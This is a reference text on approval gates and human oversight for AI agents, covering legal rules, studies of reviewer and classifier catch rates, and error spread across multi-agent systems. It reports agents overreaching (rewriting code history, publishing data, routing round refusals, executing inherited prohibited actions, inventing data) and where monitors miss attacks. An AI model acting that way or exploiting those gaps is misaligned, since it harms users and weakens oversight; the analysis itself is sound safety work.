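Calculating a score for another company can itself count as an automated decision. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, a German credit agency calculated how likely people were to repay and sent the scores to banks. The court held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the bank drew heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to an agent that rates drivers for other companies, even if an employee at each company signs the rejections. Regulators' guidelines also require meaningful human involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome, and a reviewer who approves everything does not meet that standard.

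### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer.

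Whether a system is "high-risk" depends on its purpose. One list in the Act covers areas such as employment, education, credit, critical infrastructure and policing. Another covers AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices and lifts. Ordinary purchasing is on neither list, regardless of the size of the orders. But if the manufacturer used its purchasing agent to rank job applicants, the agent would become high-risk, and the manufacturer would take on the provider's duties because it had changed the agent's purpose. A company that only uses another company's high-risk system has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

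These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, moved their start dates from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products.

Article 14 generally requires that someone can intervene, which is weaker than requiring approval. A stop button is of little use if an agent sends an email two seconds after deciding to, since nobody can reverse an email. But the article also requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. There is a good argument that an agent whose actions are fast and irreversible therefore needs an approval gate, because no other measure would let a person oversee it effectively. This is an interpretation, though, and a provider could answer that limiting the agent's tools is enough.

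The Act sets an explicit rule for one case, systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. The user may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Laws on policing, migration, border control and asylum may waive this where two checks would be disproportionate. The rule is close to NIST's dual authorisation, but NIST leaves organisations to choose which actions need two people, while the Act specifies the action itself. The Act also requires the confirmations to be separate, which reduces the chance that the second person follows the first.

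### Guidance from the cyber agencies

The most specific official advice on agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with the US agencies CISA and the NSA and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. CISA (2026) released it on 1 May. The advice is voluntary, and the NSA says organisations "are encouraged" to review it and adopt its measures.

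The agencies recommend adopting agents with security in mind and never granting them "broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems". High-impact actions should use just-in-time credentials, which the system issues when needed and which soon expire. A central decision point should check identity and authorisation for every request, and agents should not be able to change their own privileges.

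One scenario could involve a manufacturer that gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only when it installs the agent. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step.

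The advice on approval is to "prevent agents from autonomously executing high impact actions or outputs without prior human approval". The designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. This would rule out a system that asks for approval only when the model considers its own action risky. Requests to delete logs should be quarantined until a person approves them. In another scenario, this would have stopped the update agent from wiping firewall records at an insider's request.

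The agencies list "network egress", which means any traffic leaving the network, among the actions whose errors are serious enough to justify a human checkpoint. This is difficult to apply as written because it covers even a message asking Dana when the bolts will arrive. The agencies also recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, which is a better basis for deciding which outgoing messages to hold for human review.

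They suggest requiring approval from several agents for moderate stakes, and from both the agents and a person for high stakes. As with two human reviewers, the extra approvals add little unless the agents use different information or different models.

The agencies also tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Under that guidance, the purchasing agent should not read the confidential price list, even with approval gates. The same document includes detailed advice on high-impact actions, presumably because the agencies expect many organisations to use agents for riskier tasks than they recommend. Later notices were consistent with this guidance. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) called for minimum permissions and human approval of "high-impact or sensitive actions", and in August it gave individuals similar advice about their own agents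 (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026).

### Which texts require a person

The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Text | Must a person decide at the crossing? | Force |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53: AC-4, AC-6 and SC-7 | No, an enforced policy is enough | Binding on federal agencies at the impact levels that include them |
| SP 800-53: AC-3(2) and AC-4(9) | Yes, for the actions or flows that the organisation lists | Optional additions to the federal minimum |
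| NIST's overlays for agents | Nothing published | None yet |
| Executive Order 13526 | Yes, for original classification and downgrading, though software can apply the decision later | Binding on agencies, and on contractors through their contracts |
| GDPR, processors and transfers | No, but contracts and safeguards must come first | Binding |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes for significant decisions about people, unless an exception applies | Binding |
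| AI Act, Article 14 | Someone must be able to intervene, and two people must confirm a remote biometric match | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Joint guidance on agents | Yes, for high-impact actions | Voluntary |

Binding rules that require a person's involvement apply to judgments, such as whether a secret still needs protecting or whether a driver gets the work. They mostly leave the transfer of information to policy. This is sensible for ordinary software, which sends what somebody has already decided to send. But an agent often decides what to send while writing the message, so the judgment and the transfer happen together, and the person who was supposed to make the judgment may never see it.

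If the purchasing agent emails Dana the price list, none of the binding texts in the table requires anyone to approve the email first, because the prices are neither personal data nor classified and purchasing is not a high-risk use. The voluntary guidance calls for approval, and the manufacturer's own policy would too if the manufacturer had written one.

Where the rules require a person to decide, they describe the reviewer's authority, training and competence, but none specifies what share of dangerous requests the reviewer must catch.

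## Do reviewers catch dangerous crossings?

The cost test assumed that Chen catches 70% of harmful actions, which was an invented figure, and PRUDENTIA's results assumed that people always decide correctly. In 2026, several teams studied what reviewers actually catch. Most of the evidence comes from programmers who supervise coding agents, because those agents constantly prompt them for permission.

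### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic published the largest experiment in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a special test environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.)

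The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic also tried the same commands on auto mode, a setting of its coding agent, Claude Code, in which a language model classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%. In 800 cases it blocked a command that the tester had approved, and the reverse happened in only 6 cases.

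The testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed flat. Approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests closely after approving many, would produce this pattern. But Anthropic does not say whether the timing of the dangerous prompt was random, and testers who click without reading get through 50 prompts sooner. Part of the drop may therefore reflect a larger share of careless testers among those who reached 50 prompts, rather than fatigue.

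With 1,053 sessions, chance could move the overall rate by only about two percentage points either way. The artificial setting is a bigger concern. The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs and would have lost nothing if a command had destroyed it, so they may have read less carefully than someone guarding their own company's database.

The experiment may also overstate how well the classifier works in practice. Auto mode works largely by comparing an action with the user's request, and nothing the tester had asked for could justify the inserted command. Real overreach is harder to spot because it usually looks like a sensible step towards the user's goal. Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked in this experiment, and a reviewer who blocked every command would have scored 100%.

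Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published these results in the post announcing that auto mode would become the default. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he notes that 11% of the commands would still have got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for the setting to explain easily. Still, the 13.6% catch rate comes from people answering a long run of prompts about somebody else's code, so it is much weaker evidence of how well Chen would review four payments a day.

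### What people do in their own work

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this rate alone does not prove that users are careless. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Some of those rejections must be about design rather than safety, so the 39% does not measure how often users catch dangerous actions. It does show that people will read a proposal and disagree with it when it is worth reading.

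According to Anthropic, 62% of users have either used Claude Code's mode that skips permission checks or told it to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

Programmers report similar habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Only 47.7% said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, so the true picture is probably worse. Respondents do direct their attention sensibly, though, with 76.6% looking more closely at requests to write, delete or gain privileges and 63.6% at unexpected ones. Deadlines can override this caution. One interviewee who had three hours to deliver something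 said they didn't read anything.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approve at least one of seven kinds of agent action without close review. By kind of action, the share was lowest for reading secrets (21%) and highest for using the internet, outside services or connected tools (36%). This is worrying because data leaves the company through connections to outside services.

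Developers who review code closely were not reliably more careful about approving their agents' actions. Among those who closely review most or all of the code their agents write, 61% often approve some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A command can send a file to another company without leaving a trace in the code, so even a thorough code review afterwards would not reveal it.

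Developers who knew about the risks did not review more closely either. Of the developers who had heard of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu, Wermke and colleagues controlled for how long and how often people had used agents. The survey cannot separate cause from effect, so it does not show that awareness makes people careless. But it gives a company little reason to expect that training on agent incidents will make its reviewers check actions more closely before approving them.

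Developers who inspect diffs, which are line-by-line displays of what changed, were less likely to approve actions without looking closely in four of the seven categories, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Wu, Wermke and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Their survey has the usual weaknesses of self-reports, and approving a familiar, low-risk action without a close look can be reasonable.

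*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that destroyed or leaked files, or of weaknesses that would let them do so. Problems with user review were a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt did not show users what they were approving, for instance because it named a setup script but not its effects. A few reports fall into both groups. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% involved permanent loss.

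People rarely post about a disaster they prevented, so these reports can't be used to estimate how often reviewers catch dangerous crossings. They do show that fatigue is only part of the problem, because the users who approved an opaque script could have read every word of the approval prompt and still not have known the script was dangerous.

### Rules that mostly said "ask"

If repeated prompts wear people out, one remedy is to let them decide in advance which actions to allow. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this on 113 US residents who do not work in the software industry. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, which included handling email and arranging a trip to the airport. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's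 bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

Yan compared three permission designs:

- **Approve each action:** 34 people allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Automated review:** a model had allowed eight actions itself and referred the other ten to the 44 people in this group.
- **Standing rules:** 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

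Standing rules gave the weakest protection. People blocked about 60% of the overreach when they approved each action, 54% with automated review, and 40% with their own standing rules. After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than approval of each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap between standing rules and automated review was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Most of the required actions went ahead under all three designs, so the difference does not come from one group refusing everything.

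The rules people chose explain this. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which left the decision to a later prompt. The 35 people in this group each faced 7 overreach actions, or 245 in total. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these, "allow" rules let 15 run, and "ask" rules turned the other 199 into prompts. People approved 133 of those prompts, so 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran had explicit approval.

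The table shows the percentage of prompts that each group approved for the seven overreach actions.

| Overreach action | Approve each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3 | 50.0 | 61.3 |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35.3 | 36.4 | 58.6 |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3 | 40.9 | 65.2 |
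| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6 | 29.5 | 48.4 |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4 | 38.6 | 61.3 |
| Read private messages | 35.3 | 43.2 | 73.9 |
| All seven | 40.3 | 46.1 | 66.8 |

The last column could be misleading because the strictest people had chosen "never" and so never saw a prompt, but that cannot fully explain the result. Of all 245 actions, including those the rules settled, 60% still ran, compared with 40% in the group that approved each action. Yan does not claim to know why. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. People reported feeling highly in control under all three designs, so that feeling did not indicate how much they had blocked.

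People also approved actions they had earlier ruled out. Before the simulated day began, Yan asked them how they would want an assistant to handle various actions. "Ask" rules later produced 56 prompts for overreach actions that the same person had said the assistant should never take, and people approved 24 of them.

In the automated review group, the model referred all seven overreach actions to people, who then approved them 46% of the time.

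Some of these approvals were probably not errors. A user is entitled to extend a task, and most people may have liked the idea of a call to confirm the flight. The money and the bank account were also imaginary, and the session took about 11 minutes. Yan later recruited extra people for the standing-rules group, which weakened the randomisation, but the result was similar without them.

People in the approve-each-action group blocked 60% of overreach, while Anthropic's testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands. The studies differ too much to compare directly, but two differences probably contributed to the gap. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. Seven in 18 prompts were also overreach, so people had reason to keep checking. A manufacturer should expect Chen's catch rate to vary with the screen she is given.

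### How a classifier reviews an action

Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented automated reviewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that most actions never reach its classifier. Claude Code allows tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, and actions that match a user's narrow standing rules. It ignores rules broad enough to permit almost any command. It also allows edits to files inside the project, because developers can review those later in version control. The classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests, connections to outside tools, and the launch of another agent.

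The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If the answer is to block, the second looks at the same material again, reasons step by step, and makes the final decision. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. The second stage cut this to 0.4% but also released some dangerous actions that the first had caught.

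The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, so they cannot sway it into approving an action. It also does not receive tool results, because hostile text usually enters there. A separate check scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious passages. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks one, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found that job in a search or made it up, because it doesn't have the search results.

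The classifier's instructions contain more than twenty rules about what to block, including destroying or leaking data, weakening security, acting on things the agent has no reason to trust, and skipping reviews that protect other people. The classifier also checks whether the user authorised the specific action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help the user. In one internal case, Claude failed to upload a report to a company drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The user had wanted the report shared, but not with everyone, and the classifier blocked the attempt. Anthropic has since designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets externally, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

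When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person, or ends the session if nobody is there. A limit on retries makes sense, because an agent that keeps trying to reach a forbidden result may have been hijacked. But the fallback sends the most troubling sessions to the same kind of reviewer who blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands. Showing that person what the classifier had refused and why would help.

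Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several paid plans in August 2026. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps. Anthropic had published safety data only for Claude Code.

### Missing 17% or missing 81%

In April, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the first independent test of auto mode, described in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests for work on software infrastructure in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, the extent of the effects or the level of risk was not. They compared auto mode's decisions on 253 actions with the correct answers. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions, whereas Anthropic had reported a 17% miss rate for real cases in which its agent overreached.

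| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 52 real cases of overreach | 17% | 0.4%, from 10,000 ordinary actions |
| Anthropic: 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% | the same 0.4% |
| Anthropic: commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% | not reported |
| Ji and colleagues: all 253 actions | 81.0% | not reported |
| Ji and colleagues: the 160 actions the classifier reviewed | 70.3% | 31.9% |

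Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of work and see no contradiction. Their requests were deliberately difficult. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's recorded history, which the user had not mentioned. Requests with unclear limits expose this weakness, so the two results agree about what goes wrong.

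Reviewers also miss actions that are never sent to them. Of the 253 actions, 93 were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without running the classifier. Agents sometimes edited a file to do what they would otherwise have done with a command. Auto mode did worst on clean-up tasks, where it missed 92.9% of the dangerous actions. The purchasing agent's change to a supplier's bank details would raise the same problem, because it is also just an edit to a record.

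Anthropic's 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed. Because the sample is so small, the true miss rate on similar cases could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

Of the 160 actions it reviewed in Ji and colleagues' study, the classifier blocked 29.7% of the dangerous ones and 31.9% of the harmless ones. It would have done about as well by blocking actions at random. When a task is vaguely worded, then, neither a block nor an approval is good evidence of whether an action is dangerous.

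The classifier has probably improved since April. Anthropic later worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier also now checks whether the destination of a code upload is public or private. But none of the improvements Anthropic listed in August makes the classifier review ordinary project edits.

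Two further results in Anthropic's announcement support the classifier less than they appear to. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the sessions. In a prompt injection test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when the latest Claude models ran without a reviewer, so the models themselves account for most of the resistance to these attacks.

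The same test gives better evidence for automated review in general. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time without a reviewer and 5.83% with OpenAI's own automated reviewer. The reviewer stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would have worked, and still let one in seventeen through. (OpenAI has released a newer version since.)

Ben's request to "sort out the late delivery" looks a lot like the requests in Ji and colleagues' test. If he wrote "ask Dana for a new date, and change nothing", a classifier would have far less to infer. Users can probably improve an automated reviewer's accuracy more by stating limits in their requests than by changing any setting.

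### The catch rates in the cost test

Under the cost test, a gate pays when p × L × c is more than k, the cost of a review. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is harmful (p = 0.001) and causes a loss (L) of $50,000. (Both figures are invented.) Without a reviewer, the expected loss is 0.001 × $50,000 = $50 per action. A reviewer prevents the share c of that:

| Reviewer | c | Loss prevented per action |
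|---|---|---|
| Tester, average | 13.6% | $6.80 |
| Tester, after 50 or more prompts | about 5% | $2.50 |
| Classifier, same commands as the testers | 89% | $44.50 |
| Classifier, real cases of overreach | 83% | $41.50 |
| Auto mode, deliberately ambiguous requests | 19% | $9.50 |

At $5 per review, as in the earlier example, human review barely pays for itself on average and loses money once the reviewer has answered 50 prompts. The classifier costs far less to run. Its false alarms add to k, but if each one wastes $5 of somebody's time, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% adds only 2 cents per action. The 31.9% rate that Ji and colleagues measured would add $1.60.

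In the table, a classifier is worth six times as much as a person, but that ratio may not hold in general. The value of a single product ranged from $9.50 to $44.50 on different work, so a company that takes its value for c from a vendor's announcement could be wrong by a factor of more than four. Nobody has published a human catch rate for the ambiguous requests, where a person who knows what Ben meant might well do better than the classifier.

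Anthropic's numbers also allow a rough answer to whether a person should check what the classifier lets through. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers had blocked 6 of those, or about 5%. At $50 per action, the person's contribution is

$50 × 116/1,053 × 6/116 ≈ $0.28,

which would not pay for even a hurried look. In the other direction, a classifier placed behind the person would have caught 800 of the 910 commands that testers approved, which is worth about $38 per action. These figures apply to a person who sees every action. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That is reasonable if the requests are rare and the reviewer cares about the system, but none of these studies measured how much such a reviewer catches.

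### What would make human review better

The most obvious improvement is to ask reviewers for approval less often. PRUDENTIA showed that labels can remove many approval requests, and the drop from 17% to 5% suggests that reviewers would then catch a larger share of the dangerous requests that remain. Anthropic's experiment did not directly vary the number of requests, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

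Reviewers also need to see what an action will do. The best evidence for this comes from automated reviewers. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that the same command to clear out temporary files can be harmless in one project and delete the source code in another, depending on a file that the command uses. A reviewer who sees only the command can't tell these cases apart. Their system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, gives a language model a short report of the files the command changed and the connections it attempted, and then keeps or reverses the result.

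To test Caper, Wu, Chen and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites files, and paired each with a harmless version that used the same request and command. With Caper, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% for six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of the harmless versions. On a separate benchmark of 682 tasks, the harm rates were 6.7% for Caper and 14.8% to 21.2% for the others. One of the six systems was auto mode, but it used an OpenAI model as its classifier, so its result doesn't measure the performance of Anthropic's product.

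Willison could not see how any version of auto mode would stop harm hidden in a third-party software package that the agent had a plausible reason to run. Caper's report would show the package reading a password file or trying to contact an outside server. Caper has to keep the network off while the package runs, because nobody can reverse a message once it has left. The purchasing agent should likewise show Chen an email's full text, its attachments, and the name of every recipient before sending it to Dana.

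No one has tested whether people would decide better with such a report. Wu, Wermke and colleagues list it as a hypothesis for future work and warn that a preview might only make people more confident. Their finding about diffs and the 39% of plans that users reject are both encouraging. YoloFS, a system by Zhong and colleagues, applies a similar idea to the timing of review by holding an agent's file changes in a staging area until the user reviews them together at the end. On 112 routine tasks, it needed fewer interactions with the user and matched the usual success rate.

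Standing rules could help if they decided more actions without asking the user. Yan suggests showing people, while they choose a rule, which actions "ask" would send back to them and how often. Rules could also be narrower. If Ben keeps approving messages to Dana, the agent could propose a rule that allows messages to Dana but still asks about new recipients. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference, since they may reflect fatigue or a deadline. Yan's version reduces this risk by requiring Ben to confirm the rule, although he might confirm it because he is tired.

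Reviewers should also be able to specify what a refusal covers. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusal. When Chen declines to send Dana a price, she should be able to choose between "not in this email" and "do not give her prices by any means". Salerno and colleagues also recommend that prompts state whether an action can be undone and how.

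The manufacturer can measure how well its gate works by copying Anthropic's method. Every few weeks, it could add a fake request to Chen's queue, such as a payment to an account that belongs to no supplier, and record whether she refuses it. The payment software would ignore the request, so no money would move if she approved it. After a few months, the company would have a rough value of c for its own reviewer, screen and mix of requests. If Chen had missed most of the fakes, the company would know not to rely on the gate.

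## How do enforced boundaries limit the spread of a failure?

A gate that misses fake requests will miss some real ones too, so the manufacturer also has to limit the damage a bad action can do once it gets through. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the enforced boundary determines how far an instruction the gate misses can spread. Boundaries matter even without an attack, because a wrong delivery date can pass from agent to agent as easily as a hostile instruction.

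### How a failure leaves its domain

Suppose the manufacturer has divided its purchasing work among five agents, each in its own domain. One reads supplier mail, and the others place orders, plan production, pay invoices and keep the accounts.

If all five agents use the same service account, someone who takes over the mail agent can pay invoices without deceiving the payment agent. This is the attacker's simplest route, and it makes the other boundaries between the agents largely irrelevant.

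Agents that share memory can all come to accept one agent's mistake as fact. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital workspace. In 2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, and Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed and spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

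An agent that uses one memory to serve several people can also reveal one person's data to another. Reid and colleagues cite tests in which models leaked private information in roughly 40% of multi-party meeting summaries, despite explicit privacy instructions. An agent that starts helper agents may deliberately pass its memory to them. In the attack model of *When Child Inherits* (2026), text planted in one agent's memory can affect any agent that inherits that memory.

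A message between agents can cause a failure even if everything in it is true. In another of Reid and colleagues' examples, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request accurately to a booking agent, but without a departure city or class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport.

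Agents also tend to trust work that another agent has begun. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, using 20 simulated jobs such as releasing software or handling medical messages. In one condition, an agent took over a half-finished job in which the previous agent had proposed a prohibited action but not carried it out, and the new agent was told only to continue. Four models carried out prohibited actions in 0–5% of ordinary jobs and in 40–95% of inherited ones. The rates for inherited jobs were also 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when a user directly asked for the same harm. A model's refusals of harmful requests are therefore poor evidence of how it will handle another agent's unfinished work.

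Each model did each job only once per condition, and a model with weakened safeguards had written the inherited work. The experiment shows how agents respond to such work, but not how often it arises or whether they would pass it on. In at least one test, described in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent recognised hostile instructions meant for a community of agents and refused to broadcast them.

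Agents with no planned connection may still share infrastructure. Wu, Ying and colleagues examined 14 public set-ups for testing agents. One ran each agent in a separate container, an isolated compartment for software, but put all the containers on one network, so a program in one container could read data from another. The same kind of transfer failed in a different set-up that gave each job its own network. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that shared infrastructure also gave OpenAI's agents a way around their isolation in the Hugging Face incident. A shared quota can spread harm without any data moving. If five agents draw on one daily allowance of calls to an outside service, one overactive agent can use it up and halt the other four.

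### Why independence matters more than the number of barriers

In a model made for this reference, the manufacturer's five domains sit in a row, with mail first and accounts last. A failure that starts in mail has to cross four boundaries to reach the accounts, and each boundary fails with probability 0.2.

If the boundaries fail independently, the failure reaches the second domain with probability 0.2, the third with probability 0.2², and so on. The expected number of affected domains is

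1 + 0.2 + 0.2² + 0.2³ + 0.2⁴ ≈ 1.25,

and the chance of reaching the accounts is 0.2⁴ = 0.0016.

Now suppose that all four boundaries depend on one shared credential, which an attacker obtains with probability 0.2, so that they either all hold or all fail. The expected number of affected domains is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, and the chance of reaching the accounts is 0.2, which is 125 times higher. Each boundary is as strong as before, so testing them one at a time would show no difference.

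Day-to-day experience might not reveal the problem either, because four in five failures stay in the mail domain under both arrangements. After several minor incidents, the manufacturer could conclude that its boundaries work, even though those boundaries all depend on the same password.

Most real systems fall between these cases. Suppose the boundaries fail independently, except for a 1% chance of an event that opens all of them, such as the theft of an administrator's account.

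| Arrangement | Expected domains affected | Chance of reaching the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent boundaries | 1.25 | 0.0016 |
| Independent, plus a 1% chance that one event opens all four | 1.29 | 0.0116 |
| One credential opens all four | 1.8 | 0.2 |

In the middle case, most of the risk to the accounts comes from the shared event. Adding a fifth independent boundary lowers the risk only from 0.0116 to 0.0103, but halving the chance of the shared event lowers the risk to 0.0066. Two independent boundaries, which have a 0.04 chance of both failing, protect the accounts better than any number of boundaries that share the credential.

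Agents can share weaknesses that are less obvious than a common password. Agents that check each other's work can make the same mistakes even if they run on different models. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

The layout also affects how far a failure spreads. Suppose the ordering agent is a hub connected directly to the other four, with independent boundaries. A failure that starts at the hub affects 1.8 domains on average, because every other domain is one crossing away. A failure that starts in mail has to pass through the hub to reach the other three, so it affects an average of 1 + 0.2 + 3 × 0.04 = 1.32 domains.

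### Experiments with planted errors

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted one false statement, a plausible but outdated notice about where to find some data, in groups of agents and counted how many agents came to rely on it. They used six popular toolkits, two for each of three layouts: a chain, in which each agent passes work to the next; a star, in which a manager agent directs the others; and a mesh, in which all the agents talk to one another. In five of the six toolkits, every agent came to use the false statement, even though some groups included an agent assigned to review the work.

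In the two star layouts, an error planted in the manager, the agent at the center, reached 100% of agents. An error planted in a worker reached only 9.7% in one toolkit and 15.9% in the other. A company that can harden only one agent should therefore choose the manager.

The mesh shows why repeated exposure is dangerous. Xie and colleagues fitted a model in which each neighbour that has accepted an error gets one chance per round to pass it on, with probability β. If an agent has k such neighbours, it accepts the error in that round with probability

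1 − (1 − β)ᵏ.

The fitted β, the probability that an agent accepts the error from one affected neighbour, was 0.92 for the chain and 0.37 for the mesh. But an agent in the mesh with four affected neighbours accepts the error with probability 1 − 0.63⁴ ≈ 0.84. Once an agent had accepted an error, the fitted probability that it dropped the error was at most 2.5% per round.

These results depend on how believable the error was. The notice was part of the first agent's own instructions, which an agent has good reason to trust. In separate tests, bare false claims inserted into the conversation seldom affected the final result, except in one setting where they did so 46.7% of the time. When the claims were made to look credible, most toolkits produced a corrupted result in at least 85% of runs.

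*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer test of the five-domain model. Six arrangements of agents answered questions that required facts from several Wikipedia articles, with a factual error placed either in the material that all the agents shared or in one agent's input. The shared error cut average accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while the error in one agent's input cut it by about 2 to 4. Part of the difference is that more agents saw the shared error, which is also why shared sources are dangerous in practice.

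The loss of accuracy also depended on how the agents were arranged. With Qwen2.5-14B, a shared error cut accuracy from 38% to 8% in a mesh, but only from 34% to 28% in a group that revised its work in rounds. All the models were from the Qwen family, and the largest was much less capable than frontier models, so the exact losses may not apply to stronger agents.

Errors do not always grow as work passes from one agent to the next. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tested chains of two or three models that took turns revising an answer on subjects such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. In the three-model chains, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272, while factual accuracy fell slightly, from 78.9% to 76.9%. Revision may not explain all of the improvement. The models apparently always ran in the same order, since GPT-5.3's average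 score exactly matches the average for first place and LLaMA-3-70B's matches the final score in the three-model chains, so the last model may just have scored better. Later agents can plausibly correct an error about photosynthesis because they know the subject, but they have no independent knowledge of when Dana's bolts will arrive.

### What each barrier stops

No single barrier covers every route:

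| Barrier | What it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identities | one stolen credential opening several domains | a false message that another agent believes |
| Network segmentation | direct connections that nobody intended | anything sent over a permitted connection |
| Isolated execution | a program changing files or software outside its compartment | harm done through the tools it may use |
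| One-way data flow | information or commands travelling back | errors travelling in the permitted direction |
| Rate limits | many harmful actions in a short time | one large harmful action |
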